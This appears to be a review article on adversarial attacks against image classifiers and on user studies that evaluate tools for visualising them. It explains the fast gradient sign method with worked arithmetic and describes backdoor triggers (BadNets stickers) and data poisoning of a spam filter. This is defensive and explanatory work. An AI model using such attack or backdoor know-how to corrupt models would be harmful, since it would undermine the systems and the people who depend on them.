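# Do visual explanations of adversarial attacks help people judge a model's reliability? The evidence from user studies

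## Adversarial attacks, the tools that display them, and what a test with people must show

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a machine-learning model's input that makes the model give a wrong output. The altered input is called an adversarial example. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph, the model is an image classifier (a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of categories), and the change is too slight for a person to see. Since about 2017, researchers have built interactive programs, called attack visualisations, that show how an attack changes the input, the model's internal activity or its output. The builders often say that these programs help people see what a model depends on, but that claim needs to be tested with people.

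### How an attack works

The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They used an optimisation procedure to search for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network output a label they chose. They found such a change, hard to see by eye, for every sample they tried on every network they studied. Earlier researchers had found the same weakness in simple spam filters, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) recount in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide to terminology from the US standards agency NIST.

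The direction of a change to an image matters far more than its size. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still labelled 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

A much cheaper recipe followed a year later. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method, which needs a single calculation:

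x' = x + ε·sign(∇L)

Here x is the input, written as a list of numbers (one per pixel, for a grey image), and x' is the adversarial example. L is the loss, which training is meant to reduce; it is large when the model's output is far from the correct label. The gradient ∇L gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel's value rises. Taking the sign keeps only the direction, +1 or −1. The perturbation size ε is the largest change the attack may make to any pixel. This method moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient by exactly ε, in the direction that increases the loss. With ε = 0.25, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, the method gave a simple MNIST classifier an error rate of 99.9%.

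Vassilev and colleagues list designing models that resist such attacks without losing accuracy as an open problem. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) reports that most networks in the standard family of image classifiers are vulnerable.

### A worked example with three features

Take a classifier with three input features, x₁, x₂ and x₃. Call it model A. It computes

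score = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 1

and answers "yes" if the score is above zero, "no" if it is below. The input (1, 1, 1) scores 0.5, so the answer is "yes"; suppose that this is correct. The loss then rises as the score falls. An attack therefore lowers x₁ and x₃, which have positive weights, and raises x₂, which has a negative one. With ε = 0.2 the input becomes (0.8, 1.2, 0.8).

| Term | Weight | Original value | Adds to score | Altered value | Adds to score |
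|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| x₂ | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| x₃ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Bias | | | −1 | | −1 |
| Score | | | 0.5 | | −0.2 |

The score is now −0.2, so the answer flips to "no". Each of the three small changes lowered the score, and together they lowered it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.2 × 3.5 = 0.7. An image has thousands of pixels rather than three features, so changes too small to see in any one pixel can add up to a large change in the score.

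The same arithmetic gives the size of the smallest attack that works, since any ε above 0.5/3.5, or about 0.14, flips this input's label. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines a classifier's robustness at a point as the size of the smallest change that alters its label. For a linear model with a cap on the change to each feature, this is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights. An input is vulnerable when this number is small.

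For the input (2, 1, 1), model A's score is 2.5, and an attack needs an ε above 0.71 to flip the answer. This input is about five times harder to flip, but the model is the same, and x₁ still counts for four times as much as x₃. Feature dependence, which is how much the output changes when a given feature changes, is determined by the weights alone, while vulnerability also depends on how close the input is to the boundary between the two answers.

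The two can come apart the other way round as well. Let model B swap the outer weights:

score = 0.5x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃ − 1

Model B gives (1, 1, 1) the same score of 0.5 and has the same threshold of 0.14. The fast gradient sign method also changes the input to the same (0.8, 1.2, 0.8), which gets the same new score of −0.2. The two models depend mainly on different features, but the sign function discards the information that would distinguish them. A person shown the original input, the altered input and the flipped answer would therefore see identical displays for both models.

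An attack that minimises the ordinary straight-line distance instead preserves the relative sizes of the weights, because the best change is proportional to them. That change is roughly (−0.19, +0.10, −0.05) for model A and (−0.05, +0.10, −0.19) for model B. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues write that studying adversarial perturbations helps to show which features a classifier uses, and for this kind of attack on this kind of model they are right in principle. That does not establish that a person can identify those features from a picture. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s and displayed both its weights and the optimal fast-gradient perturbation, which raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They remark that the perturbation is "not readily recognizable to a human observer" as having anything to do with 3s and 7s.

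### Do attacks on deep networks reveal what the network uses?

The linear example is a simplification for teaching. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that deep networks are vulnerable to these attacks because they behave almost linearly around each input, but measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradict this. An input and its fast-gradient counterpart lay in different linear regions of the network, and the network was more non-linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. A deep network therefore has no short list of weights that gives each feature's importance, which can vary from one input to the next.

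There is good evidence that adversarial attacks exploit features the network relies on. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) made slight adversarial changes to training images and gave each image the wrong label that the attack had targeted. To a person, the resulting images look mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on them did well on ordinary, correctly labelled test images, so the tiny changes must have carried real information about the categories. Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features. They predict the label, but a small change can reverse them, and people cannot make sense of them. Anyone building a display of an attack therefore has to work with features that the model depends on but that viewers may be unable to name.

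Some attacks do not even exploit features of that kind. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) attacked one network, then tested each successful adversarial example on four more copies trained the same way from different random starting points. If the copies barely reacted, the researchers attributed the attack to a blind spot specific to the first network. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, close to 40% of the successful attacks at ε = 3/255 shifted the other copies' outputs by less than a tenth of the usual gap between the two categories. At ε = 8/255 the figure was 0.2%. The attacks with the smallest perturbations, which make the most striking demonstrations, are therefore also the most likely to reflect a quirk of one set of weights.

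### Backdoored models, saliency maps and feature synthesis

The attacks discussed so far exploit weaknesses in honestly trained models. A backdoored model, which some papers call "trojaned" or "poisoned", has been deliberately trained to give a chosen wrong output when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built a traffic-sign classifier that mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs when a special sticker was present. Training it to respond to triggers such as a yellow Post-it note reduced its accuracy on clean images by less than one percentage point, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have caught the fault. Researchers measure a backdoor's strength by its attack success rate, the share of test inputs for which the trigger produces the intended wrong output. People can easily spot triggers like these in an image,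 but *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) describes later ones that people cannot perceive. A display that helps with stickers might not help with those.

Saliency maps and feature synthesis images appear alongside attack visualisations. A saliency map is an overlay that marks the pixels an algorithm scores as important to one prediction. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*, a survey by Hohman, Kahng and colleagues (2018), describes it as a heatmap of the pixels that most strongly support the decision. Feature synthesis generates a new image and adjusts it until it strongly activates a chosen part of the network or produces a chosen output. It commonly uses the same gradients as an attack, but the result need not stay close to a real photograph.

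Synthesised images can look meaningful, but that impression may be misleading. Szegedy and colleagues collected the real images that most activated single units of a network and found that they shared visible themes, such as a particular pen stroke. The images that most activated random mixtures of units shared visible themes too. People easily find a theme, whether or not it belongs to a distinct part of the network.

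### The claim, and three questions inside it

Norton and Qi (2017) believed their *ADVERSARIAL-PLAYGROUND* was the first visualisation platform for adversarial examples. The user picks a handwritten digit, sets the attack strength with a slider, and sees the original and altered digits side by side with the classifier's likelihood for each label. Norton and Qi write that the tool enables non-experts to understand why an adversarial example succeeds, but they measured speed and the success of the attacks. Drawing the images in the user's browser, for instance, cut the response time by about 1.5 seconds.

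The claim had become more specific by 2020, when Das, Park and colleagues published *Massif*, a tool that shows the neurons an attack activates or suppresses. According to their abstract, its views help people understand which input features are "most vulnerable and important for correct predictions". They had planned an evaluation with users but not yet run it. The phrase also groups vulnerability with importance, which the linear example shows are different properties, since a feature can be important to a model on inputs whose predictions no small attack will flip.

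Hohman and colleagues list several reasons for visualising neural networks, among them teaching, interpreting a model's decisions and choosing between models. A tool might serve one of these purposes and fail at the others, so it helps to divide the claim into three questions:

- Does the person understand attacks in general?
- Does the person know what this model depends on?
- Does the person judge correctly whether this model is reliable?

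Understanding attacks in general means knowing facts that hold for nearly all classifiers, such as that a small, well-chosen change to the input can flip an answer and that a larger ε makes this easier. A student could learn these facts from a textbook without seeing the model on the screen. Understanding what a model depends on requires knowledge of that particular model. For model A above, this means knowing that x₁ outweighs x₃, which neither the general theory nor the fast-gradient display shows.

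Judging reliability is harder still, because a successful attack is very weak evidence that one classifier is worse than another. An attacker with enough access can nearly always find one, so a viewer who trusts every model less after watching an attack is right about classifiers in general but has learned nothing specific to the model attacked. Comparisons between models are more informative, though they need a stated purpose. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Crawford and colleagues, an ordinary network classified 94.1% of unaltered images correctly, against 87.8% for a network of the same design trained on adversarial examples. Under attack at ε = 8/255, their accuracy fell to 0.7% and 61.6%, respectively. Which network is more reliable depends on whether anyone is likely to tamper with the inputs, so an experimenter who asks participants to pick the better model has to settle that beforehand.

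### What a test needs

A test of any of these questions needs a ground truth, a known correct answer against which the experimenter can score participants' responses. Questions about attacks in general are easy to score because a quiz can have an answer key. Questions about what a deep network depends on are harder because nobody has a full list. Backdoored models help here, since the experimenter knows which models have a trigger and what it looks like. Participants' own statements that a tool was helpful, or that a model now makes more sense, can't be checked in this way.

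A test with people also needs a control condition, a group or a version of the task without the tool under test, because people bring a good deal of skill without a tool. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images. For most of the images, they picked the machine's label at rates well above chance. If people using an attack visualisation did equally well, the result would look impressive even though the tool might have contributed nothing.

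Experimenters usually arrange the comparison in one of two ways. In a between-group design, they randomly assign each participant to work either with the tool or without it. Because people differ a lot in skill, the groups have to be fairly large before a difference in their averages means much. In a within-person design, everyone works under both conditions, which removes differences in skill from the comparison, but practice and fatigue can affect the results. To deal with this, experimenters have half the participants start with the tool and half without, and use different models in the two parts so that nobody can carry an answer over. A quiz before and after a session also compares people with themselves, but on its own it has no control condition.

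Studies of attack visualisations and related tools use five main kinds of evidence. A usage scenario, in which a tool's authors describe how a real or imagined user might work with it, can show that the display could plausibly lead to an insight. Expert interviews can show whether practitioners find a tool usable and relevant to their work, but seldom whether their conclusions about a model are true. A before-and-after quiz can show that people know more at the end of a session, but not whether the improvement came from the display, the accompanying text or seeing the questions a second time. A controlled experiment with planted faults can show that the display itself led to more correct judgements about particular models, at least for faults like those planted. A large survey can measure fairly precisely how often people draw the right answer from a given picture, but it usually shows them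 fixed images instead of a tool they can explore.

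## Usage scenarios and expert interviews reported by the tools' authors

Developers of attack visualisations have mostly supported their claims with usage scenarios, case studies and interviews with a few experts. The value of this evidence depends on who used the tool, who chose the examples and whether anyone checked the conclusions.

### Two displays for learners

Norton and Qi modelled Adversarial-Playground on TensorFlow Playground, a web page that many classes have used to experiment with small neural networks. The attacks in Adversarial-Playground include the fast gradient sign method and one that changes only a few pixels but may change each of them a lot. Norton and Qi tested a faster version of this second attack on 10,000 test digits, without human participants. With a 15% cap on altered pixels, it fooled the classifier 81.6% of the time, against 82.4% for the original, and took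 0.47 seconds instead of 0.75.

The page also offers only one classifier. Norton and Qi write that a choice of several, including some hardened against attack, would help users distinguish the quirks of a model from the behaviour of an attack. With only one, users can learn that attacks work and that stronger ones work more often, but they cannot compare the classifier with others.

Seven years later, Ding, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *AdvAttackVis*, again used handwritten digits to introduce beginners to attacks. The user trains a second network to produce perturbations and uses it to attack a classifier with 99.1% accuracy. The interface has six linked views, including the attack success rate for each digit and a saliency map for each adversarial example. Ding and colleagues say the map explains why an attack succeeds or fails. However, the viewer still has to work out why the marked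 pixels led to a wrong answer. Ding and colleagues base their claim that the system is usable and effective on a case study of this one attack on this one classifier. The case study can show that the views work together, but not what a beginner would learn from them.

### Following an attack through a network's neurons

Massif and Bluff, both published in 2020 by the same group at Georgia Tech, show what happens inside InceptionV1, a 2014 network that classifies photographs into 1,000 categories. In these tools, a neuron is a unit of the network that responds to some visual pattern wherever it appears in the image.

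Das and colleagues describe a user of Massif who starts by choosing an original class, such as giant panda, a target class for the attack, such as armadillo, and the attack's type and strength. The software then compares the network's activity on clean and attacked panda images. For each set, it draws a graph of the most active neurons and the connections that contribute most to their activity, and then it merges the two graphs.

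Massif sorts the neurons in the merged graph into three groups: suppressed neurons, which respond strongly only to the clean images; emphasised neurons, which respond strongly only to the attacked ones; and shared neurons, which respond strongly to both. Each neuron appears as a feature synthesis image, and pointing at it shows patches of real photographs that activate the neuron strongly.

Finally, Massif ranks the neurons by vulnerability. It repeats the attack at different strengths and records how each neuron's activity changes. A neuron that changes greatly under a weak attack counts as more vulnerable, and the display places it closer to the shared group. The ranking measures how easily an attack can change a neuron, not how much the output depends on it. In the three-feature example, a ranking by amount of change would rank x₁ and x₃ equally, although x₁ counts for four times as much.

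*Bluff* (Das, Park and colleagues, 2020) adds a third set of images, clean pictures of the class that the attack targets. This lets it split the neurons into four groups: those important only for pandas, only for armadillos, for both, or only for attacked images. Massif's emphasised group mixes neurons that armadillos normally activate with neurons that neither animal normally activates. To score a neuron, Bluff takes its highest activation in each image, then the median of these values across the set. It measures how much the attack excites the neuron by subtracting the median for clean images from the median for attacked ones.

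In the panda case, Bluff highlights a neuron that Das and colleagues call "brown bird". They reason that an armadillo looks more like such a bird than a panda does, because it is small, roundish and brown. This neuron helps activate later neurons for scales, bumps and mesh. The explanation is plausible, but people chose the neurons' names by looking at pictures. Szegedy and colleagues showed with their random mixtures that an apparent theme is weak evidence of a neuron's role.

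### An imagined user and some informal feedback

The evidence for Massif is a usage scenario about an imagined user, Hailey, who is studying the panda-to-armadillo attack. After looking through the suppressed and emphasised neurons, she focuses on one layer, where three emphasised neurons look related to armadillo skin. She interprets them as a scales pattern, baskets and a bumpy texture. The ranking puts scales first, and she decides to inspect the neurons in that order because she presumes it is more efficient to protect the most vulnerable ones. She then traces the bumpy-texture neuron back to four neurons in the previous layer: a shared neuron for black circles, and emphasised neurons for spider legs, a granular texture and the face of a white, hairy dog. The scenario ends when she decides to investigate these further.

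The tool's builders invented Hailey, so she uses it as they intended. She never misreads an image or wastes time on a neuron that turns out not to matter. A real user might have wondered what a white dog's face has to do with an armadillo. She also reaches no conclusion that anyone could check, for instance by switching off the neurons she suspects and rerunning the attack.

Das and colleagues had planned, but not yet run, a study that would include such a check. They were adding a function for deleting neurons, and they intended to recruit students with basic knowledge of deep learning to edit the network for several pairs of classes. They would score the edits by how much they reduced the success rate of a targeted attack, which aims for a particular wrong label. They would also survey the students before and after, asking whether Massif had given them deeper insight into how the network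 fails and what they had considered while editing.

The plan's main strength is that it would measure what students did to the network rather than whether they liked the tool. It has no stated control condition, however. A student could also defeat the armadillo attack by deleting so many neurons that the network no longer recognised armadillos at all, so the score would also need to include accuracy on clean images. It would be useful to compare the students with a script that deleted Massif's top-ranked neurons, since the script might do as well as they did.

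The scenarios for Bluff have no Hailey, and one of them reports a numerical result. Das and colleagues compared a weaker and a stronger attack and counted the neurons that were highly active under attack but important to neither class:

| Original class and wrong label | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Diamondback snake, labelled vine snake | 28 | 9 |
| Ambulance, labelled street sign | 42 | 16 |
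| Panda, labelled armadillo | 29 | 8 |

The Bluff paper concludes that weaker attacks work through many unrelated features, a tactic it calls "death by a thousand cuts". Three pairs of classes are too few to support a general conclusion, and software could count the same neurons for hundreds of pairs without anyone looking at a graph. The comparison may also be uneven, because at each strength Bluff analyses only the images whose classification the attack changed. A weak attack changes mainly the vulnerable images, so part of the difference may come from the images rather than the attacks.

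Das and colleagues mention positive preliminary feedback from researchers, students and collaborators who tried Bluff, but do not report how many people tried it, any tasks they were given or their answers. They left user studies to future work and describe these as evaluations of the tool's usability and functionality, which would not necessarily test whether anyone understands the network better.

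### One expert, one panda, two explanations

AEVis has a much fuller record of use by real experts. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) describe the tool in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. They designed it with two members of the team that won both the targeted and the non-targeted attack competitions at NIPS 2017, a leading machine-learning conference. The two experts helped set the requirements, tried successive prototypes and carried out the case studies, using the competition's images and their own team's attack. Two of the tool's authors, Hang Su and Jun Zhu, also co-wrote the paper on that attack. Working closely with experts is a sensible way to design a tool for specialists, but it meant that the people judging AEVis had close ties to the people who built it.

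AEVis displays datapaths, the neurons and connections most responsible for a prediction. The user compares the datapaths of clean and attacked images layer by layer, then zooms in on groups of neurons and finally on single neurons. The main case study used ResNet-101, an image classifier that labelled 96.3% of the clean images and 0.9% of the attacked images correctly.

The first expert picked an altered panda image that the network had labelled as a guenon, a kind of monkey. He found the layer where the datapaths for the clean and altered images began to differ. Neurons there that respond to a black patch like a panda's ear were active for the clean image but not for the altered one. The same was true of panda-face neurons in the next layer. This explained why the network no longer labelled the image as a panda. To explain the monkey label, he looked at where the monkey-face neurons were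 responding and found a dark strip between two bright ones in the top right corner of the image. A guenon's face has such a pattern, and he took this to be the reason. He said AEVis "helps me find such causes quickly and effectively".

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020) published a new version of the tool under the same title and invited this expert back to examine the same panda. This time he noticed that the strip was also in the unaltered photograph, which the network had not mistaken for a monkey, so the strip alone could not explain the error. He concluded that the perturbation had made the network detect an eye in that corner, and that the eye and the strip together resembled a monkey's face. He also traced the missing ear to an earlier layer, where neurons had failed to respond to the edge between black and white.

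The second explanation is better than the first, but the first was specific and plausible too, and it had satisfied a leading specialist who was using the tool as intended. Nobody tested either explanation independently. The expert confirmed his account of the missing ear by repeating the analysis in two later layers of the same display. A more direct test would have been to restore the edge neurons' activity in the altered image and see whether the label changed back to "panda", but the case study reports no such test.

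Cao and colleagues acknowledge that datapaths have no ground truth. They expected an attack to move an image's datapath away from that of the original and towards that of the wrong class, so they scored their extraction method by how often it found this pattern. When they compared each attacked image with the most similar image from the wrong class, their method found the pattern in 4.2% of cases across 100 classes, against 1.1% for an earlier method. The definition is strict because it requires steady movement through the last eight layers, but the low figure still suggests that few attacks give as clear a picture as the panda example.

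### Interviews and guided sessions

Ma, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Vulnerabilities to Adversarial Machine Learning through Visual Analytics*, studied data poisoning, in which an attacker adds misleading examples to the training data so that the retrained model mislabels a chosen input. Their tool calculates how many examples an attacker would need to add to flip the model's prediction for each training example, then shows how the attack would affect the model and the neighbouring examples.

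One case study concerned a spam filter trained on 400 emails. An attack on one email took 51 insertions and raised the number of undetected spam messages from 16 to 30. An expert working with the researchers was interested in attacks that needed fewer insertions, such as a 29-insertion attack on another email. That attack reduced the share of spam the filter caught by 0.07, compared with 0.09 for the first. Anyone can check these effects by retraining the filter, which makes them firmer evidence than the explanations of the panda. But the tool's opening table already lists the number of insertions and the effect of each attack, so the case study provides little evidence that the more elaborate views help.

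Ma and colleagues then held a group interview of about 90 minutes with four specialists in adversarial machine learning, one of whom was their collaborator. The researchers introduced the tool, took the group through both case studies and let them explore the same data. At the end, the experts gave free-form answers to six questions, which covered whether the tool supported the intended tasks, fitted their daily work and presented the core information well.

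The answers were largely favourable. All four agreed that the combination of views helped, and one thought the display could help reduce the number of insertions an attack needs by showing which were unnecessary. The most informative comment was the collaborator's criticism that the researchers often had to repeat what the views and symbols meant during the first hour. That left the experts little time to discover anything by themselves, and in a group, one person's opinion can easily influence the others.

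Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe their tool in *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*. It ranks the neurons in a network's last convolutional layer by their vulnerability and marks the part of the image each one responds to. They recruited two experts who were not co-authors. Both were full-time research scientists with doctorates who focused on adversarial deep learning.

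In one case study, Li and colleagues examined pictures of planes that an attack had caused a network to classify as cars. One neuron responded to the wheels in clean pictures of planes, and another to the wheels in clean pictures of cars. After the attack, the plane neuron was inactive and the car neuron responded to the plane's wheels. Li and colleagues inferred that the network had identified the wheels as a car's.

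Each expert spent about 90 minutes with the researchers, who guided them through cases like this one, paused at findings that prompted comments, and finished with a think-aloud discussion and an open interview. The experts were therefore responding to insights the builders had already reached, though both added ideas of their own. One wanted to retrain the network with the wheels masked, so that it would have to learn other features of cars. The other suggested pasting a car's wheels into a picture of a plane to see how the network reacted. This experiment could have shown that the wheel explanation was wrong, but the paper reports it only as a suggestion. Li and colleagues list their reliance on expert users as a limitation and plan to recruit people with different levels of expertise.

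### The case for asking a few experts

Usage scenarios and expert interviews are reasonable ways to evaluate a specialist tool. Few people know enough about attacks on neural networks to use AEVis or Li and colleagues' system, and Ma and colleagues' session suggests that even qualified people may need an hour's training. The work is also open-ended. As the first AEVis expert said, different adversarial examples may fail for different subtle reasons. A researcher therefore can't easily write an answer key in advance, and a quiz with fixed answers might miss the unexpected discoveries that people build such tools for.

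Experts also help improve the tools. Two of the four requirements for AEVis emerged only during its development with the experts. Li and colleagues' vulnerability measure altered only one patch of the image at a time, and one of the scientists they interviewed said it should consider the combined effect of several image features.

These sessions don't show whether the experts would have done worse with the methods they already had. One scientist in the study by Li and colleagues said that his colleagues mostly used separate pieces of Python code to produce visual evidence, which would have been a natural control condition. Ma and colleagues asked their experts what they could find with the system that would be difficult to discover without visualisation, but the experts had to answer by imagining the comparison.

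These evaluations also involve too few experts to estimate how often a tool works. If an expert chosen at random has a probability p of finding the right explanation with a tool, two experts will both succeed with probability p². Even if p were only 0.22, this would happen about one time in twenty. For four successes out of four, the corresponding value of p is 0.47. The real uncertainty is greater, because the builders did not choose their experts at random and seldom had a way to tell whether an explanation was right.

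Even a few experts could provide better evidence if each diagnosed one planted fault with the tool and another with their usual code.

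## A before-and-after quiz with learners: the AdvEx study

*Panda or not Panda?* (You, Tse and Zhao, 2023) presents AdvEx, a browser-based attack visualisation from the University of Waterloo, designed for people who know some machine learning but little about attacks. Twelve such people took a quiz before and after a session with the tool. The quiz had an answer key, which none of the interviews above had. Scores rose steeply, but the study's design makes it hard to tell how much of the rise came from the displays.

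### What the user sees

For the learner study, You and colleagues used CIFAR-10 images and the fast gradient sign method. AdvEx displays two models side by side, such as an ordinary network and one of the same design trained on adversarial examples. The user picks a perturbation size with a slider, from 0 to 0.03 in steps of 0.01, and presses a button to launch the attack. Two bars for each model then show its accuracy on the clean and attacked images.

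Next to the bars, each model has a map on which every circle represents an image. The colour of the circle's left half shows the image's true class, and the colour of the right half shows the model's current prediction. The software positions each circle by taking the long list of numbers that the network produces just before its final layer and compressing it to two coordinates, so images that the model represents similarly tend to lie close together. During an attack, the circles move across the map, and the right halves of some change colour.

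Clicking a circle opens an explainer for that image. It shows the original, the perturbation and the altered picture, along with the model's confidence in each of the ten classes before and after the attack. A button starts an animation of how the attack works, with a written explanation at each step. AdvEx also has an opening tutorial and more text below the displays. You et al. gave text and graphics equal weight because they thought earlier tools offered too little background reading.

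### Twelve learners and two quizzes

The participants were ten men and two women aged 21 to 31, recruited at a local university. They rated their own experience from 1 (novice) to 7 (expert), with a median of 4 for machine learning and 1 for adversarial machine learning. They first took a nine-question quiz, with four "checker" questions on basic machine learning and five on material that AdvEx teaches. A specialist who had co-invented a leading defence against attacks helped write the questions.

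Participants then had five minutes for the tutorial and up to 30 minutes to explore the tool. They knew that a second quiz would follow and that the top three scorers would earn an extra $10. The second quiz had 19 questions, the original nine plus ten new ones on material that AdvEx teaches. You et al. excluded two people who had answered fewer than half of the checker questions correctly at the start. The remaining ten used the tool for 16.17 minutes on average.

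| Questions | Before, 10 people | After, 10 people | Before, all 12 | After, all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic machine learning (4, then the same 4) | 85% | 82.5% | 75% | 77.08% |
| Taught by AdvEx (5, then 15) | 50% | 93.33% | 51.67% | 90% |
| Whole quiz (9, then 19) | 65.56% | 91.05% | 62.04% | 87.28% |

Among the ten, scores on taught questions rose from 50% to 93.33%. A paired t-test, which compares each person's second score with their first, gave t = −6.482 and p = 0.00011. (t is negative because the test subtracts the later score from the earlier one.) With all 12 people, the result was t = −5.88, also with p = 0.00011. A gain this consistent is very unlikely to be due to chance, even in such a small group.

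Scores on the checker questions, the closest thing the study has to a control, hardly changed. If participants had simply tried harder the second time, they might have improved on these questions too. This is a weak check, though, because the ten participants started at 85% and had little room to improve.

The percentages for taught questions are based on five questions before the lesson and fifteen after, ten of them new. If the new questions were easier than the old ones, the comparison exaggerates the gain. The published averages limit the size of that exaggeration. The average score afterwards, 93.33%, is 14 correct answers out of 15. At most five of those can have been to old questions, so participants averaged at least nine out of ten on the new ones. By the same reasoning, they averaged between four and five on the five old questions, up from 2.5, a gain of between 1.5 and 2.5 questions.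 That is still a substantial improvement, and remembering the first quiz cannot explain the high score on the new questions. But we don't know how many of the new questions these participants could have answered beforehand.

You and colleagues infer from the results for all 12 participants that AdvEx also works for people without a grounding in machine learning. Only the two excluded participants are relevant to that claim. The averages with and without them imply that their average score on the taught questions rose from 60% to about 73%, a much smaller gain than that of the other ten.

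### Why the effect size is so large

The t statistic is the average gain divided by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of people's gains divided by √n. Dividing t by √n therefore gives the within-person effect size d, the average gain measured in standard deviations of the gains:

d = 6.482/√10 ≈ 2.05

By a common convention, an effect size (d) above 0.8 is large. The average gain of 43 percentage points implies a standard deviation of about 21 points for individual gains, and the 95% confidence interval for the average is roughly 28 to 58 points. With all 12 participants, d is about 1.70.

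An effect size measures how large and how uniform a change was, whatever caused it. If ten people read a page containing the answers, and five then gained 40 points and five gained 50, their effect size would be about 8.5, even though they had used no visualisation. Large effect sizes are easy to get when people start with almost no knowledge of a topic, study it for a quarter of an hour and take a test minutes later.

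The gain in the AdvEx participants' quiz scores combines the effects of the slider, the bars and the maps with those of three other sources of help. The tutorial explained what an adversarial attack is, and participants could return to it at any time. The text below the displays covered the same subject in more depth. The first quiz had also shown them five of the questions, so they knew some of what to look for.

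Much of what the learners gained may well have come from the text. In *CNN Explainer*, Wang, Turko and colleagues (2020) watched 16 students use a similar tool for learning how image classifiers work. Many were drawn to an animation of a small window sliding across an image, but reported understanding the operation only after using other features, such as the written annotations or a view of the formula. One said that the animation alone did not make it easy to understand. Wang and colleagues suggested that animation may help people check an idea they have already formed, and wrote that testing this would take a rigorous controlled experiment.

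### The reasons for having no comparison group

You and colleagues give two reasons for not comparing AdvEx with anything else. The first is that no equivalent tool existed. Adversarial-Playground offers only a fraction of what AdvEx's single-image explainer does, and Bluff focuses on the behaviour of individual neurons. The second, added in a 2024 revision, is that AdvEx supplements ordinary teaching and is not meant to replace it, so they left out a group taught that way. They cite the evaluations of CNN Explainer and GAN Lab as precedents.

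The lack of an equivalent tool is a reason not to compare AdvEx with a rival product, but the study could still have included a control group. One group could have used the tutorial and text without the interactive displays, while another used all of AdvEx for the same length of time. Any difference in scores would then have come from the displays. Even a comparison with a much simpler tool would have measured what the extra views added.

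The second reason actually supports such a design. If the tool is a supplement, it is useful to know whether text plus displays teaches more than the same time spent on text alone.

*Diffusion Explainer* (Lee, Hoover and colleagues, 2023) showed that comparing a visual tool with text was practical. The tool explains how Stable Diffusion, an image generator, turns a written prompt into a picture. Each of 56 non-experts used both the tool and a popular blog post on the same subject, with half starting with the tool. Forty-four preferred the tool. On a five-point scale, participants rated the tool 4.29 for explaining one of the generator's main settings and the post 2.91.

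The blog post covered technical matters that the tool left out, so the two differed in content as well as format. Lee and colleagues used short quizzes only to confirm that people had engaged with each source, and they kept only participants who answered at least two of the three questions correctly for both. The results therefore show which source people liked and found helpful, but they don't show which one taught them more.

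The AdvEx study by You and colleagues improves on the earlier studies they cite by measuring learners' knowledge. In *How Does Visualization Help People Learn Deep Learning?* (2020), Kahng and Chau observed six people using GAN Lab, a tool for learning about a type of generative model, and collected their ratings. They noted that quizzes before and after a session were standard in older research on teaching algorithms, but doubted that such questions would carry over to complex, probabilistic models. The AdvEx quiz shows that researchers can write such questions about at least a well-defined attack.

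A controlled version would need a harder quiz, though. The AdvEx group averaged 14 out of 15, so a group that read only the text could have scored nearly as well even if it had understood much less. It would also need more participants, about 64 in each of two groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between them. The AdvEx paper calls for a larger sample and for tests with other attacks and datasets, but it does not list the missing control group among its limitations.

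### Ratings and expert interviews

The learners rated AdvEx before they took the second quiz, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The median was 6 for each of the statements that they had learned about attacks, would recommend the tool, found that it complemented the text, felt engaged and enjoyed it. The median for feeling stressed was 1.5. The lowest rating for engagement was 4, from a participant who wanted to write code. Another participant thought the visualisations were sufficient on their own, though nobody in the study had used them without the text.

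You and colleagues also interviewed seven experts on adversarial machine learning, six of whom had taught the subject and two of whom had helped set the tool's requirements. Each expert spent up to 30 minutes on the fast gradient sign method and up to 30 more on ZOO, an attack that needs only a model's inputs and outputs. They had four models to examine and a list of suggested tasks, and they commented aloud both as experts and as they imagined a learner would. All seven thought the tool was easy to pick up and of great benefit to learners, though they were only imagining how learners would respond.

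The experts' observations about the models are more relevant to reliability. In the paper's first version, which quotes them more fully, one expert said that a ResNet design withstood the fast gradient sign method better than a VGG design but had no such advantage against ZOO. This claim is about particular models and could be corrected if wrong, unlike the explanations of the panda that experts drew from AEVis. But the expert could have made it from little more than the accuracy bars, so it is not evidence that the maps helped.

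The experts found a flaw in the maps that makes vulnerable inputs harder to identify. Once an attack is under way, a circle with two colours may be an image that the attack caused the model to misclassify or one that it had already misclassified, because the map shows the true class and the current prediction but not the original prediction. Participants also pointed out that they could not view the same model at two attack strengths side by side, which would have made it easier to see which images' predictions change first.

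### Knowledge of attacks and knowledge of a model

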